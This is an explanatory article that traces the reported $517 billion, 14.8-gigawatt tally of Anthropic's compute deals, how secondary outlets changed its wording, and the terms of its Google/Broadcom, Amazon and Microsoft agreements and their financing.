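# The deals behind the count of $517 billion and 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity for Anthropic

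## Where do the figures of $517 billion and 14.8 gigawatts come from?

The figures of $517 billion and 14.8 gigawatts come from *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, an article by Valida Pau that The Information published on 6 September 2026. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, needs compute (chips, servers and the data centers that hold them) to train its models and run them for customers, and it gets most of it from other companies. The article's totals cover about a dozen compute deals that Anthropic had signed since October 2025, for at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of up to $517 billion. Amazon and Google account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts. Anthropic itself never published either total.

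Anthropic rushed to secure computing capacity because demand for Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for office work, rose so fast in 2026 that, according to The Information, it took the company by surprise. Anthropic even rented servers from SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which competes with it through the AI developer xAI.

### What a deal for compute buys

A gigawatt is a billion watts. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares that with the power needs of a city the size of San Francisco, and says a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion or more. Developers measure data centers by power because electricity tends to limit how many chips a site can run more than floor space does. For comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

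A gigawatt is a loose measure of computing. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt that starts up in 2029 should provide much more computing than one running today. Companies also measure power at different points. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the size of five data centers meant for Anthropic in "critical IT capacity", which is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and the rest of the building. Anthropic describes what it gets from Amazon only as "up to 5GW of new capacity".

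Four families of chip will draw this power. Google has its TPU, which it develops with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs, a more general type of AI chip, to any buyer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found all four in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which became public on 26 October. The prospectus also describes software, developed over years, that distributes Anthropic's work across the different chips and cloud companies. Without such software, a total in gigawatts across rival chips would mean little in practice, because spare capacity on one kind could not relieve a shortage on another. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) expected Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips to peak in 2027, and custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of the total by the end of the decade.

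Anthropic buys different things in different deals. The simplest purchase is cloud service, in which the supplier runs its own servers in its own data center and rents them out ready for use. Microsoft sells compute this way, and so do the neoclouds, newer companies such as Lambda and Nscale that mainly rent out AI chips. Anthropic can also buy or lease chips, in which case it needs somewhere to put them. Or it can sign a hosting lease, which covers a building with a power connection but no chips.

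These purchases differ widely in price. 22V Research estimated that recent rentals of Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers from Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 billion per gigawatt a year, while a powered building without servers costs about $2 billion. The contracts also differ in length. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). So it is impossible to work out a deal's gigawatts from its price, or the reverse, without knowing which of these things Anthropic is paying for.

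Chips and buildings also raise a problem of double counting. Epoch AI says Anthropic leases more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems under one set of contracts and, under another, space in the data centers that will house them. A dollar total should include both sets of contracts, but adding the gigawatts of the chips to those of the buildings would count much of the same capacity twice.

### How the wording changed on the way to ServerNews

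On 8 September, two days after the original, the Russian trade site servernews.ru ran a short item by Ruslan Avdeev, *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Avdeev credited the American outlet and repeated its warning that there might be other, unreported deals, but left out several other qualifications.

Parekh quotes the key sentence of the original, in which Anthropic "could tap" "at least 14.8 gigawatts" in the coming years. ServerNews reports that Anthropic *will* use 14.8 gigawatts, and it changes the cost from "up to" $517 billion to "about" $517 billion. It also gives no period for the spending, although most of the money is due over roughly ten years. Avdeev was not responsible for all of this, since the headline in The Information had already left out "up to".

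The lost words matter because they mark the dollar total as a maximum and the power total as a minimum. "At least" 14.8 gigawatts means that the reporters' list of deals may be incomplete. It does not guarantee Anthropic that much capacity, because the sum includes capacity that was itself stated as a maximum. For Amazon, Anthropic announced a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years and capacity of *up to* 5 gigawatts, so the limits on money and power are the reverse of those in the tally.

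Parekh values the SpaceX contract at up to $45 billion. Either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice, so the full amount comes due only if neither does. Readers can't tell from the figure of "about $517 billion" that it combines amounts like this with amounts Anthropic has firmly promised to pay.

The omission of the ten-year period matters because $517 billion spread evenly over a decade would be about $52 billion a year. That is still a huge bill, but far less than owing the full amount in the near future.

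Similar figures appeared within weeks and are easy to confuse with this one. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* cited a confidential draft of the prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. That figure is Anthropic's own and covers fewer suppliers, so its closeness to $517 billion does not confirm the reporters' arithmetic. In October, The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* referred to $530 billion of "data center leasing deals". If that is the September tally updated, the label is too narrow, because the tally also included cloud service and chips. By November, the total in Anthropic's amended filing was about $895 billion, with payments running through 2045, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026).

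### What the reporters counted

The original article is behind a paywall. Its headline, opening lines and topic tags are free to read, but the itemised list is publicly available only through other people's summaries. The fullest summary is in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese-language article by the journalist 龙 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from there. The reporters used public statements and earlier reporting to count deals made since October 2025, including rented cloud capacity, chip purchases and data center leases. They left out 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic had secured before October, a figure ServerNews attributes to an anonymous source. Including that capacity would bring the total to between 15.8 and 16.8 gigawatts. 龙 also relays warnings that Anthropic may have other, undisclosed agreements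 and may not use all the capacity it has signed for.

This method relies heavily on "earlier reporting". The summaries give Amazon and Google a joint cost of more than $300 billion. Anthropic announced the Amazon part at more than $100 billion, which leaves around $200 billion for Google. That matches the price in Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), which came from a story in The Information that cited one person with knowledge of the matter. So nearly two-fifths of the $517 billion appears to rest on a single unnamed source. That person may well have been right, but the Google part of the tally is weaker than the Amazon and Microsoft parts, where Anthropic announced the commitments itself.

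The summaries only partly overlap. 龙 gives the joint figure for Amazon and Google, a combined figure for Lambda and Nscale, and figures for Microsoft, SpaceX and Fluidstack, which is building data centers with Anthropic in Texas and New York. 龙 also lists a lease in Kentucky from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, a multi-gigawatt purchase of Google's TPUs, and 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. Parekh gives the same figures for Amazon and Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale, Fluidstack, and TeraWulf. One source is a Chinese paraphrase and the other is an American newsletter that quotes the article directly, so their agreement is decent evidence that at least these items were in the original article.

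The list in ServerNews is longer and less reliable as a guide to the tally. It gives prices for Google, Nscale, Fluidstack and Riot Platforms, another company with a data center lease, but not for Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Lambda, AMD, Akamai, CoreWeave or a company called Volta Infra. It omits TeraWulf. Avdeev linked many of the names to the site's own earlier stories and introduced several with a phrase meaning "deals are also known with", so some may be his additions. Riot Platforms has better support because it is among the original article's topic tags, along with SpaceX, Google, Lambda and TeraWulf. The tags don't include Akamai, CoreWeave or Volta Infra. ServerNews also mentions more than a dozen letters of intent for data center leases, without giving a price or power capacity for any of them. A letter of intent is usually a step short of a binding contract.

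The reports disagree about what the largest item, worth $200 billion, covers. The Reuters headline calls it a "cloud deal with chip capacity", while ServerNews describes it as a supply of TPUs that Anthropic will be able to operate without Google's direct involvement. The difference matters for the gigawatt total because chips that Anthropic runs itself need a building to house them, and the tally also includes buildings, so the same capacity could be counted twice. Neither 龙 nor ServerNews explains whether the reporters checked for this.

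### The earlier plan for $180 billion

Most accounts of the $517 billion total compare it with the $180 billion that Anthropic told investors in December 2025 it would spend on rented servers through 2029. The new total is almost three times as large, but treating it as an update of the old one is wrong, or at least far too simple. Avdeev did so in ServerNews, writing that the sum had probably risen a lot since then and had now passed half a trillion dollars.

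The $180 billion appears to have had two parts. In February 2026 The Information reported, from Anthropic's forecasts, that the company expected to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $80 billion through 2029 to run Claude on their servers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) repeated that figure. The other part is $100 billion for training, which appears in the headline of Ben's Bites' *Anthropic expects to pay Amazon, Google, and Microsoft $80B+ total*. Press accounts of the plan differ, and in May The Decoder put Anthropic's budget with the same three companies at roughly $200 billion by 2029.

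The most obvious difference between the two totals is the period they cover. If the plan covered the four years from 2026 to 2029, it came to $45 billion a year, while the tally spread evenly over ten years comes to $52 billion a year. The tripling almost disappears in this crude comparison, but an even spread understates the increase in the early years. The SpaceX contract ends in May 2029, the Lambda and Nscale contracts last six years, and Google's reported $200 billion covers about five, so a large part of the $517 billion falls early in the decade. Anthropic's bill up to 2029 has therefore very probably risen well above what it told investors, though we can't work out by how much from the two totals alone.

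The tally also differs in scope from the plan, which was a forecast of server rental. The tally is a sum of agreements, and it includes chips for Anthropic to install and buildings to house them, which are not server rental in the ordinary sense.

The two sums also overlap. Anthropic announced its Microsoft deal, worth at least $30 billion, in November 2025, a month before it gave investors the $180 billion figure, so that figure presumably already included the Microsoft servers. The $180 billion plan would also include rent on the 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic held before October 2025, which the $517 billion tally excludes. Subtracting $180 billion from $517 billion therefore does not give the amount that Anthropic added after December.

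## What did Google and Broadcom agree to supply?

Google and Broadcom most likely agreed to supply a little over 6 gigawatts of TPU capacity. More than 1 gigawatt was due in 2026 under a deal from October 2025, and another 5 gigawatts should start to arrive in 2027 under agreements from April 2026. Some press reports describe the April agreements in a way that would add 3.5 gigawatts to that total. The reported price of $200 billion for the 5 gigawatts is less certain than the capacity, because neither Google nor Anthropic gave a price when they announced the deal.

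Broadcom is part of a deal for Google's chips because it helps make them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can produce, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Anthropic can therefore rent TPUs in Google's cloud or get the hardware through Broadcom and run it elsewhere.

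### October 2025: up to a million chips

On 23 October 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs. It valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) published the same figures on the same day. Neither company gave a minimum number of chips.

Neither company named the chip generation. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, but only as part of Google's range. Ironwood is still the obvious guess for chips due in 2026. A gigawatt for a million chips is 1 kilowatt per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would run about 5 million chips, or fewer if later generations draw more power.

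### April 2026: from "multiple gigawatts" to five

On 6 April 2026, three companies published accounts of the next agreement. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027, with the vast majority of it in the United States. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, called it the company's largest compute commitment so far, but Anthropic did not give a price or an exact amount of power. Google Cloud (2026) said the capacity would come partly through its own cloud services and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom.

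Broadcom gave the specific number in a report that companies listed in the United States file with the securities regulator about important events. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) puts the capacity that Anthropic will get through Broadcom at approximately 3.5 gigawatts, beginning in 2027. A company can face legal consequences for a false statement in such a filing, so this is good evidence for the size of the deal. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will use all the capacity, because Broadcom added that Anthropic's consumption depends on its "continued commercial success" and that the parties were still talking to operational and financial partners.

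The same filing describes a long-term agreement between Broadcom and Google on future TPUs, and a second agreement on networking and other components that could run as late as 2031. Tom's Hardware put the 2031 date in the subtitle of its story about Anthropic, so readers could easily mistake it for the end of Anthropic's contract. Broadcom gave no end date for Anthropic's deal and described it as separate from the agreements with Google.

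Broadcom gave no dollar amounts. According to Tom's Hardware, analysts at the bank Mizuho had estimated after Broadcom's March earnings call that the company would take in $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. The 3.5 gigawatts only starts in 2027, so Mizuho evidently expected Broadcom to sell a lot of hardware for Anthropic's use before then.

News came on 24 April that Google Cloud would provide Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of capacity over the next five years, with several more gigawatts possible later (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal*). As part of the same package, Google would invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) put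 Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14% in June, with a contractual cap of 15%.

| | 23 October 2025 | 6 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 1 million TPUs, probably Ironwood | "Next-generation" TPUs | TPUs, presumably the same generation as on 6 April |
| Power | Well over 1 GW (Anthropic, Google Cloud) | "Multiple gigawatts" (Anthropic), of which about 3.5 GW through Broadcom (Broadcom) | 5 GW, with several more possible (TechRepublic) |
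| Price | Tens of billions of dollars (Anthropic) | None given | About $200 billion (The Information, relayed by The Decoder) |
| Term | None given | None given | Five years (TechRepublic, The Decoder) |
| Start | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 (The Decoder) |

### The report of $200 billion

The Information reported the $200 billion price in May. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the spending starts in 2027 and is part of the 5-gigawatt agreement.

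The reported price of $200 billion for 5 gigawatts looks reasonable, although the price per gigawatt depends on how quickly the capacity arrives, and nobody has published a schedule. If all 5 gigawatts ran for the full five years, Anthropic would pay $8 billion per gigawatt a year, half of the $16 billion that 22V Research estimated for recent rentals of Nvidia servers. If the capacity instead grew steadily from nothing to 5 gigawatts over the five years, it would average 2.5 gigawatts, and Anthropic would pay $16 billion per gigawatt a year. The real schedule probably lies somewhere between these two, which would put the price below the Nvidia estimate, as expected for chips that should cost less to rent. This check is rough, and a total of $150 billion or $250 billion would also pass it.

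Google's accounts offer some indirect support. Its cloud backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned, roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion. The Information put Anthropic's commitment at over 40% of the total. A contract of around $200 billion would explain most of the jump. But Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google's filings include the Anthropic deal only in the total, without naming the company, so outsiders can't confirm the amount from them.

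The backlog also helps clarify the disagreement over whether Anthropic is paying for cloud service or for chips. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google's finance chief told analysts the cloud backlog includes agreements to sell TPU hardware. So a "Google Cloud" commitment in Google's accounts can include chips that never enter a Google data center, and the $200 billion could cover both cloud service and chips.

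It may also leave out some of the TPU costs. Anthropic's share-sale documents later gave separate amounts for the two suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports at least $121.3 billion for Google in the amended version, and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports $161.2 billion of leases from Broadcom.

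### Is the 3.5 gigawatts part of the 5 gigawatts?

The two April announcements add up to 5 gigawatts if the larger figure includes Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts, and to 8.5 gigawatts if it doesn't. The difference is almost a quarter of the 14.8-gigawatt total.

The case for 8.5 gigawatts comes mainly from press coverage on 24 April. TechCrunch's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute* describes the Broadcom agreement for 3.5 gigawatts, then reports that the new investment expands it, with Google Cloud providing "a fresh 5 gigawatts". TechRepublic also names Google Cloud alone as the supplier. Google Cloud had distinguished its cloud services from TPUs supplied through Broadcom, so a strict reader could conclude that the 5 gigawatts from Google Cloud exclude anything supplied through Broadcom.

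Anthropic's own list of its deals, however, suggests that the 3.5 gigawatts are part of the 5 gigawatts. When Anthropic announced its SpaceX contract on 6 May, it listed its other large agreements, including "A 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom", due to start coming online in 2027. This single entry names both suppliers and has the same start date as Broadcom's filing. Anthropic was trying to show customers how much capacity it had coming, so it had little reason to leave out a separate 3.5 gigawatts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic gave the same total for Google and Broadcom when it announced a funding round in late May.

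Broadcom's filing also fits this, since it describes the 3.5 gigawatts "as part of the multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to. So a larger total already existed on 6 April, and Google Cloud was already going to deliver some of it. If that total was 5 gigawatts, 3.5 come through Broadcom and the other 1.5 through Google Cloud.

The dates also suggest that the news of 24 April wasn't a new purchase on top of the one from 6 April. Google's backlog of more than $460 billion was as of the end of March. If it includes Anthropic's $200 billion, as The Information's report implies, the parties had signed the contract for 5 gigawatts before either April announcement. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's list, because the reporters may only have been comparing the sizes of the two numbers.

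The Information seems to have counted the 3.5 gigawatts as part of the 5. It attributed 11 gigawatts to Amazon and Google together. Subtracting Amazon's 5 leaves 6 for Google, which matches the 5 gigawatts from April plus a gigawatt from October. If the 3.5 gigawatts had been added separately, Amazon and Google would have accounted for 14.5 of the 14.8 gigawatts, leaving 0.3 for every other supplier, which is as much as SpaceX's first data center provides on its own.

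So the 3.5 gigawatts is very probably part of the 5. The October gigawatt seems to be separate, because it was due in 2026, a year before the April capacity starts, and Tom's Hardware describes the 3.5 gigawatts as additional to it.

### How Anthropic gets TPUs outside Google's cloud

TPUs for one gigawatt cost roughly $35 billion, more than Anthropic could comfortably pay up front. For the hardware it runs outside Google's cloud, Anthropic relies on a leasing vehicle, a company that exists only to borrow money, buy the chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom announced the first such deal on 9 June 2026 with two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone.

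Early reports put it at about $36 billion. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, gives that figure from early June, before the deal had closed. The final amount was slightly lower, at $34.5 billion of debt plus $800 million of equity from Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, according to Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. From that story and Epoch AI's account, the arrangement works like this:

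1. Anthropic commits to lease racks of TPUs for five years. The vehicle has no other business, so this promise of rent is the main thing its lenders are relying on.
2. The vehicle borrows from investors by selling three classes of notes. Banks bought $6 billion of A1 notes, which pay 1 percentage point more than US government bonds. Insurers and other institutions bought $24 billion of A2 notes at 5.75%. The last $4.5 billion, the B notes, pays 8.5%.
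3. The investors hand over the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 installments over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, but keeps ownership, so that they can serve as collateral.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If there is a loss, the A1 and A2 investors get their money back before the B investors do.
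6. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale brings in too little to repay the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom makes up the difference. The B investors get no such help.

Broadcom's promise lowers the interest on the loan. The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of the promise, because A2 holders are also repaid first, which makes their notes safer. Investors still lent $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's rent and the resale value of used chips.

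Accounts differ on how much Broadcom promised to cover. Quartz (2026) says Broadcom must cover the full balance owed to the A1 and A2 investors, which would be $30 billion at most. Cape Fear Advisors found a maximum of $29 billion in Broadcom's quarterly report, a better figure because Broadcom had to state it formally. The two figures might be consistent, because the exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic may therefore have repaid some of the debt before the last racks are in place.

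The term "off balance sheet", often used for this kind of deal, is only partly accurate. The vehicle's borrowing stays on the vehicle's books unless accounting rules treat Anthropic as the party that controls it. But Cape Fear Advisors note that under American rules, a company that leases equipment normally records the rent it owes as a liability, so Anthropic would normally still have a liability on its own books even though someone else buys the chips.

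The $35 billion loan pays for chips, and Anthropic's rent repays the loan, so adding both to Anthropic's compute bill would count the same chips twice. The announcement also includes a goal by Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. That goal covers several AI developers, including OpenAI, and only the first deal, for a little over 1 gigawatt, is identified as Anthropic's.

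### Which chips the vehicle buys, and where they go

The vehicle doesn't seem to pay for the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom announced in April, because the dates don't match. Apollo (2026) describes the chips as a "previously-announced" expansion of more than 1 gigawatt, with deployment starting in mid-2026, while the 3.5 gigawatts begins in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors do link the two, and Broadcom mentioned talks with financial partners in the same filing that announced the 3.5 gigawatts.

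The October 2025 deal is a better match, since it was for well over a gigawatt in 2026. It would also explain why Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion from Anthropic that year. But Anthropic presented the October deal as an expansion of its use of Google Cloud, and these chips are going into data centers that Fluidstack runs. The plan may always have been to split the million TPUs between Google's buildings and others, or it may have changed. It seems less likely that the vehicle's chips belong to neither deal. If they do, Anthropic has another gigawatt that doesn't appear in any of Google's announcements, and the total would be over 7 gigawatts rather than over 6.

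Smalera lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported locations. Epoch AI identifies five projects that will house the TPUs, all leased through Fluidstack: Lake Mariner, Barber Lake, Abernathy, River Bend and Meridian Arc. Together they have about 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, enough for the vehicle's chips but far too little for another 3.5 gigawatts. When Anthropic and its suppliers announced the capacity due from 2027, they did not name sites for it.

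### Broadcom's notes of up to $42 billion

Anthropic can also put off paying for TPUs by borrowing from Broadcom, an arrangement that became public only after The Information published its tally. On 1 October, Reuters reported from the draft prospectus that Broadcom had agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. The story, which KSL carried as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, ties the loan to a five-year lease of TPU capacity worth $125.2 billion, so the loan could cover about a third of the rent.

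That lease may well cover the 3.5 gigawatts, though the Reuters story gives no power figure for it. If it does, $125.2 billion works out to about $36 billion per gigawatt, close to what the first vehicle is paying for its chips. The comparison is rough because rent includes financing costs and a purchase price doesn't.

The contract appeared on 26 October among the exhibits to the public prospectus. It took effect on 31 March 2026, a week before the April announcement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Each quarter an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a rental fee for the equipment. Instead of paying all of it in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. Broadcom provides no cash under this agreement, and Anthropic can use the notes only for that fee.

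The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract defines as a breach period. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either. It is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a billion dollars of rent paid with notes grows to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.19 billion after two. Interest on the full $42 billion would come to around $3.8 billion in a year.

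This borrowing is expensive. Investors in the leasing vehicle accepted 8.5% on the B notes, which Broadcom does not back. Broadcom's own notes can also be converted into Anthropic shares, a feature that usually lets a borrower pay less interest. Anthropic did not expect to issue any of these notes before its share sale. They look most useful as a reserve for a period when the chips have arrived but the revenue to pay for them has not.

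They might be hard to use in a crisis, though. According to the Reuters story, certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and also limit Anthropic's ability to pay them with notes. Anthropic had also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April, and might have to add more. Anthropic's prospectus warns of potential conflicts of interest, since Broadcom would be both its lender and the supplier of hardware it can't easily replace.

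Anthropic blacked out the prices per pod, a large block of connected TPUs, so the contracts don't show what it pays for each chip. It also blacked out the revenue targets attached to Google's investment.

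## What did Amazon and Microsoft agree to supply?

Amazon agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on its Trainium chips, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. In November 2025, Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract for up to 1 gigawatt more. Anthropic's spending is a firm commitment in both deals, but the companies announced only a maximum for the power.

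The companies announced these terms themselves:

| | Amazon, 20 April 2026 | Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised spending | More than $100 billion over ten years | $30 billion, no term given |
| Maximum power | 5 GW | 1 GW on top of the $30 billion purchase |
| Chips | Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, plus Graviton processors | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems |
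| First deliveries | New Trainium2 in the first half of 2026; nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026 | No date given |
| Investment in Anthropic | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion later | Up to $10 billion from Nvidia, up to $5 billion from Microsoft |

### Amazon: up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium

Anthropic was short of capacity when it signed with Amazon. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic admitted that this growth had hurt Claude's reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. The week before, OpenAI had argued that Anthropic had made a strategic mistake by not buying enough compute, according to GeekWire.

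This probably explains why the first deliveries were of Trainium2, the oldest chip in the deal, which Amazon was already installing in large numbers. Anthropic expected a significant amount of Trainium2 in the second quarter and Trainium3 at scale later in the year. Neither company said how many chips this involved or how the "nearly 1GW" was split between the two generations. More than 4 of the 5 gigawatts would have to come after 2026, and the companies announced no dates for them.

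The agreement also covers Trainium4, and Anthropic can buy later generations when Amazon releases them. Committing this early is less risky for Anthropic than it would be for most customers, because it has some say in the chips' design. Amazon says its chip designers at Annapurna Labs talk with Anthropic's engineers almost daily and use what they learn from training Claude to shape the next Trainium.

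Amazon says the $100 billion also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Part of the new capacity will be in Asia and Europe, for inference (running a finished model for its users). Anthropic will also use some of the new capacity for Claude in Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models.

### Is Project Rainier part of the 5 gigawatts?

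Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips when it signed the April agreement. Many of them, perhaps nearly all, are in Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic's work. Amazon gave the first details in December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS details Project Rainier AI compute cluster*, 2024). On 29 October 2025, it announced that the cluster was running with nearly half a million chips.

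Rainier is built from what Amazon calls UltraServers, each a group of four servers with 16 Trainium2 chips per server. Fast cables connect all 64 chips in an UltraServer directly, and a separate network connects UltraServers within and between data centers. Anthropic rents the machines through EC2, one of Amazon's cloud services. Amazon says the cluster provides more than five times the compute that Anthropic used to train its previous models.

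In its account of the launch, Amazon says Rainier is spread across several American data centers but names only one location, St. Joseph County in Indiana. In a press report, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying there are also sites in Pennsylvania and Mississippi, and reports that most of the chips do inference.

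Amazon did not say how much power Rainier draws, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* describes seven finished buildings in Indiana that hold nearly 500,000 chips, on a campus that should eventually have 30 buildings and draw up to 2.2 gigawatts. If the buildings are all alike, each draws about 73 megawatts, and the seven draw about half a gigawatt. That is roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, or about 1 gigawatt for a million chips. The estimate would be too low if some of those 500,000 chips were in the other states.

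The 5 gigawatts almost certainly don't include the million chips Anthropic already had. Anthropic described the 5 gigawatts as new and mentioned those chips separately. It also presented the deal as quick relief for overloaded servers, but if the existing chips draw about 1 gigawatt and were included, the promised "nearly 1GW" by the end of 2026 would add nothing.

Rainier belongs instead in the 1 to 2 gigawatts that The Information left out of its tally. By October 2025, Amazon had been building the cluster for Anthropic for most of a year. The cluster's 1 gigawatt fits within that range and leaves some room for whatever capacity Anthropic was renting from Google.

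The line between the older and new contracts is less clear for the chips that arrived in the first half of 2026. Amazon took most of a year to put up the first seven buildings in Indiana, so Trainium2 chips due within ten weeks of signing must have gone into buildings it had started long before April. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers by satellite, had forecast just under a million Trainium2 chips on the largest campus alone. Amazon may have promised some of these chips to Anthropic under an older contract and then included them in the new one. That would put the same capacity in both the 5 gigawatts and the earlier 1 to 2. Any overlap is limited to the Trainium2 part of the nearly 1 gigawatt, so it can't change the tally much.

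The Rainier name also doesn't identify which contract a chip belongs to. Converge Digest counted only seven of the 30 planned buildings as complete, and Amazon could well use the rest of the campus for Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips under the April agreement.

### What releases Amazon's investment

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026. It added $5 billion with the new agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, "tied to certain commercial milestones". Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes the $20 billion as an option, which makes it sound as if Amazon could simply choose whether to invest it.

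The prospectus describes something closer to a credit line for Anthropic. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic can then draw on it, and Amazon receives shares in return. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the units in the contract it published, so outsiders can't tell how many gigawatts release each $5 billion.

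Amazon invested the first $5 billion of the $20 billion within ten weeks of the agreement, so either the first milestone was easy to meet or Amazon paid without waiting for it. Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) summarises, list two purchases of Anthropic shares for $5 billion each. Amazon counted one of them against the $20 billion, which left $15 billion. By the end of that quarter, Amazon had invested $18 billion in total, which would rise to $33 billion if Anthropic drew the rest.

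Amazon may end up holding some of its new investment as debt. Its contracts limit its stake in Anthropic to 12%, although Amazon can waive the limit. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic had not converted into shares because that would have taken Amazon over 12%. Any new money that would take Amazon over the limit also stays as an interest-free loan, which Anthropic may eventually have to repay.

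The $25 billion in the April package is a quarter of the $100 billion that Anthropic promised to spend. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's product. That description fits at most a quarter of this deal, since Anthropic has to get the other $75 billion or more from its customers and other investors. GeekWire notes that Amazon made a similar arrangement with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion alongside a $100 billion cloud deal.

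### Microsoft: $30 billion of Azure and up to a gigawatt more

Anthropic (2025), Microsoft and Nvidia announced in identical text on 18 November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and "to contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt".

The companies wrote that Anthropic had "committed" to contract for up to an extra gigawatt. The commitment has no lower limit, so a very small order would satisfy it. In practice, this gives Anthropic about as much freedom as an option would, though the companies didn't use that word.

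In the Microsoft deal too, "additional" means that the gigawatt comes on top of whatever the $30 billion buys. The companies gave no power figure for the $30 billion. At 22V Research's estimate of $16 billion per gigawatt a year, that sum would pay for a full gigawatt for less than two years, or about a quarter of a gigawatt for seven years. On a literal reading, then, the deal could provide somewhat more than 1 gigawatt.

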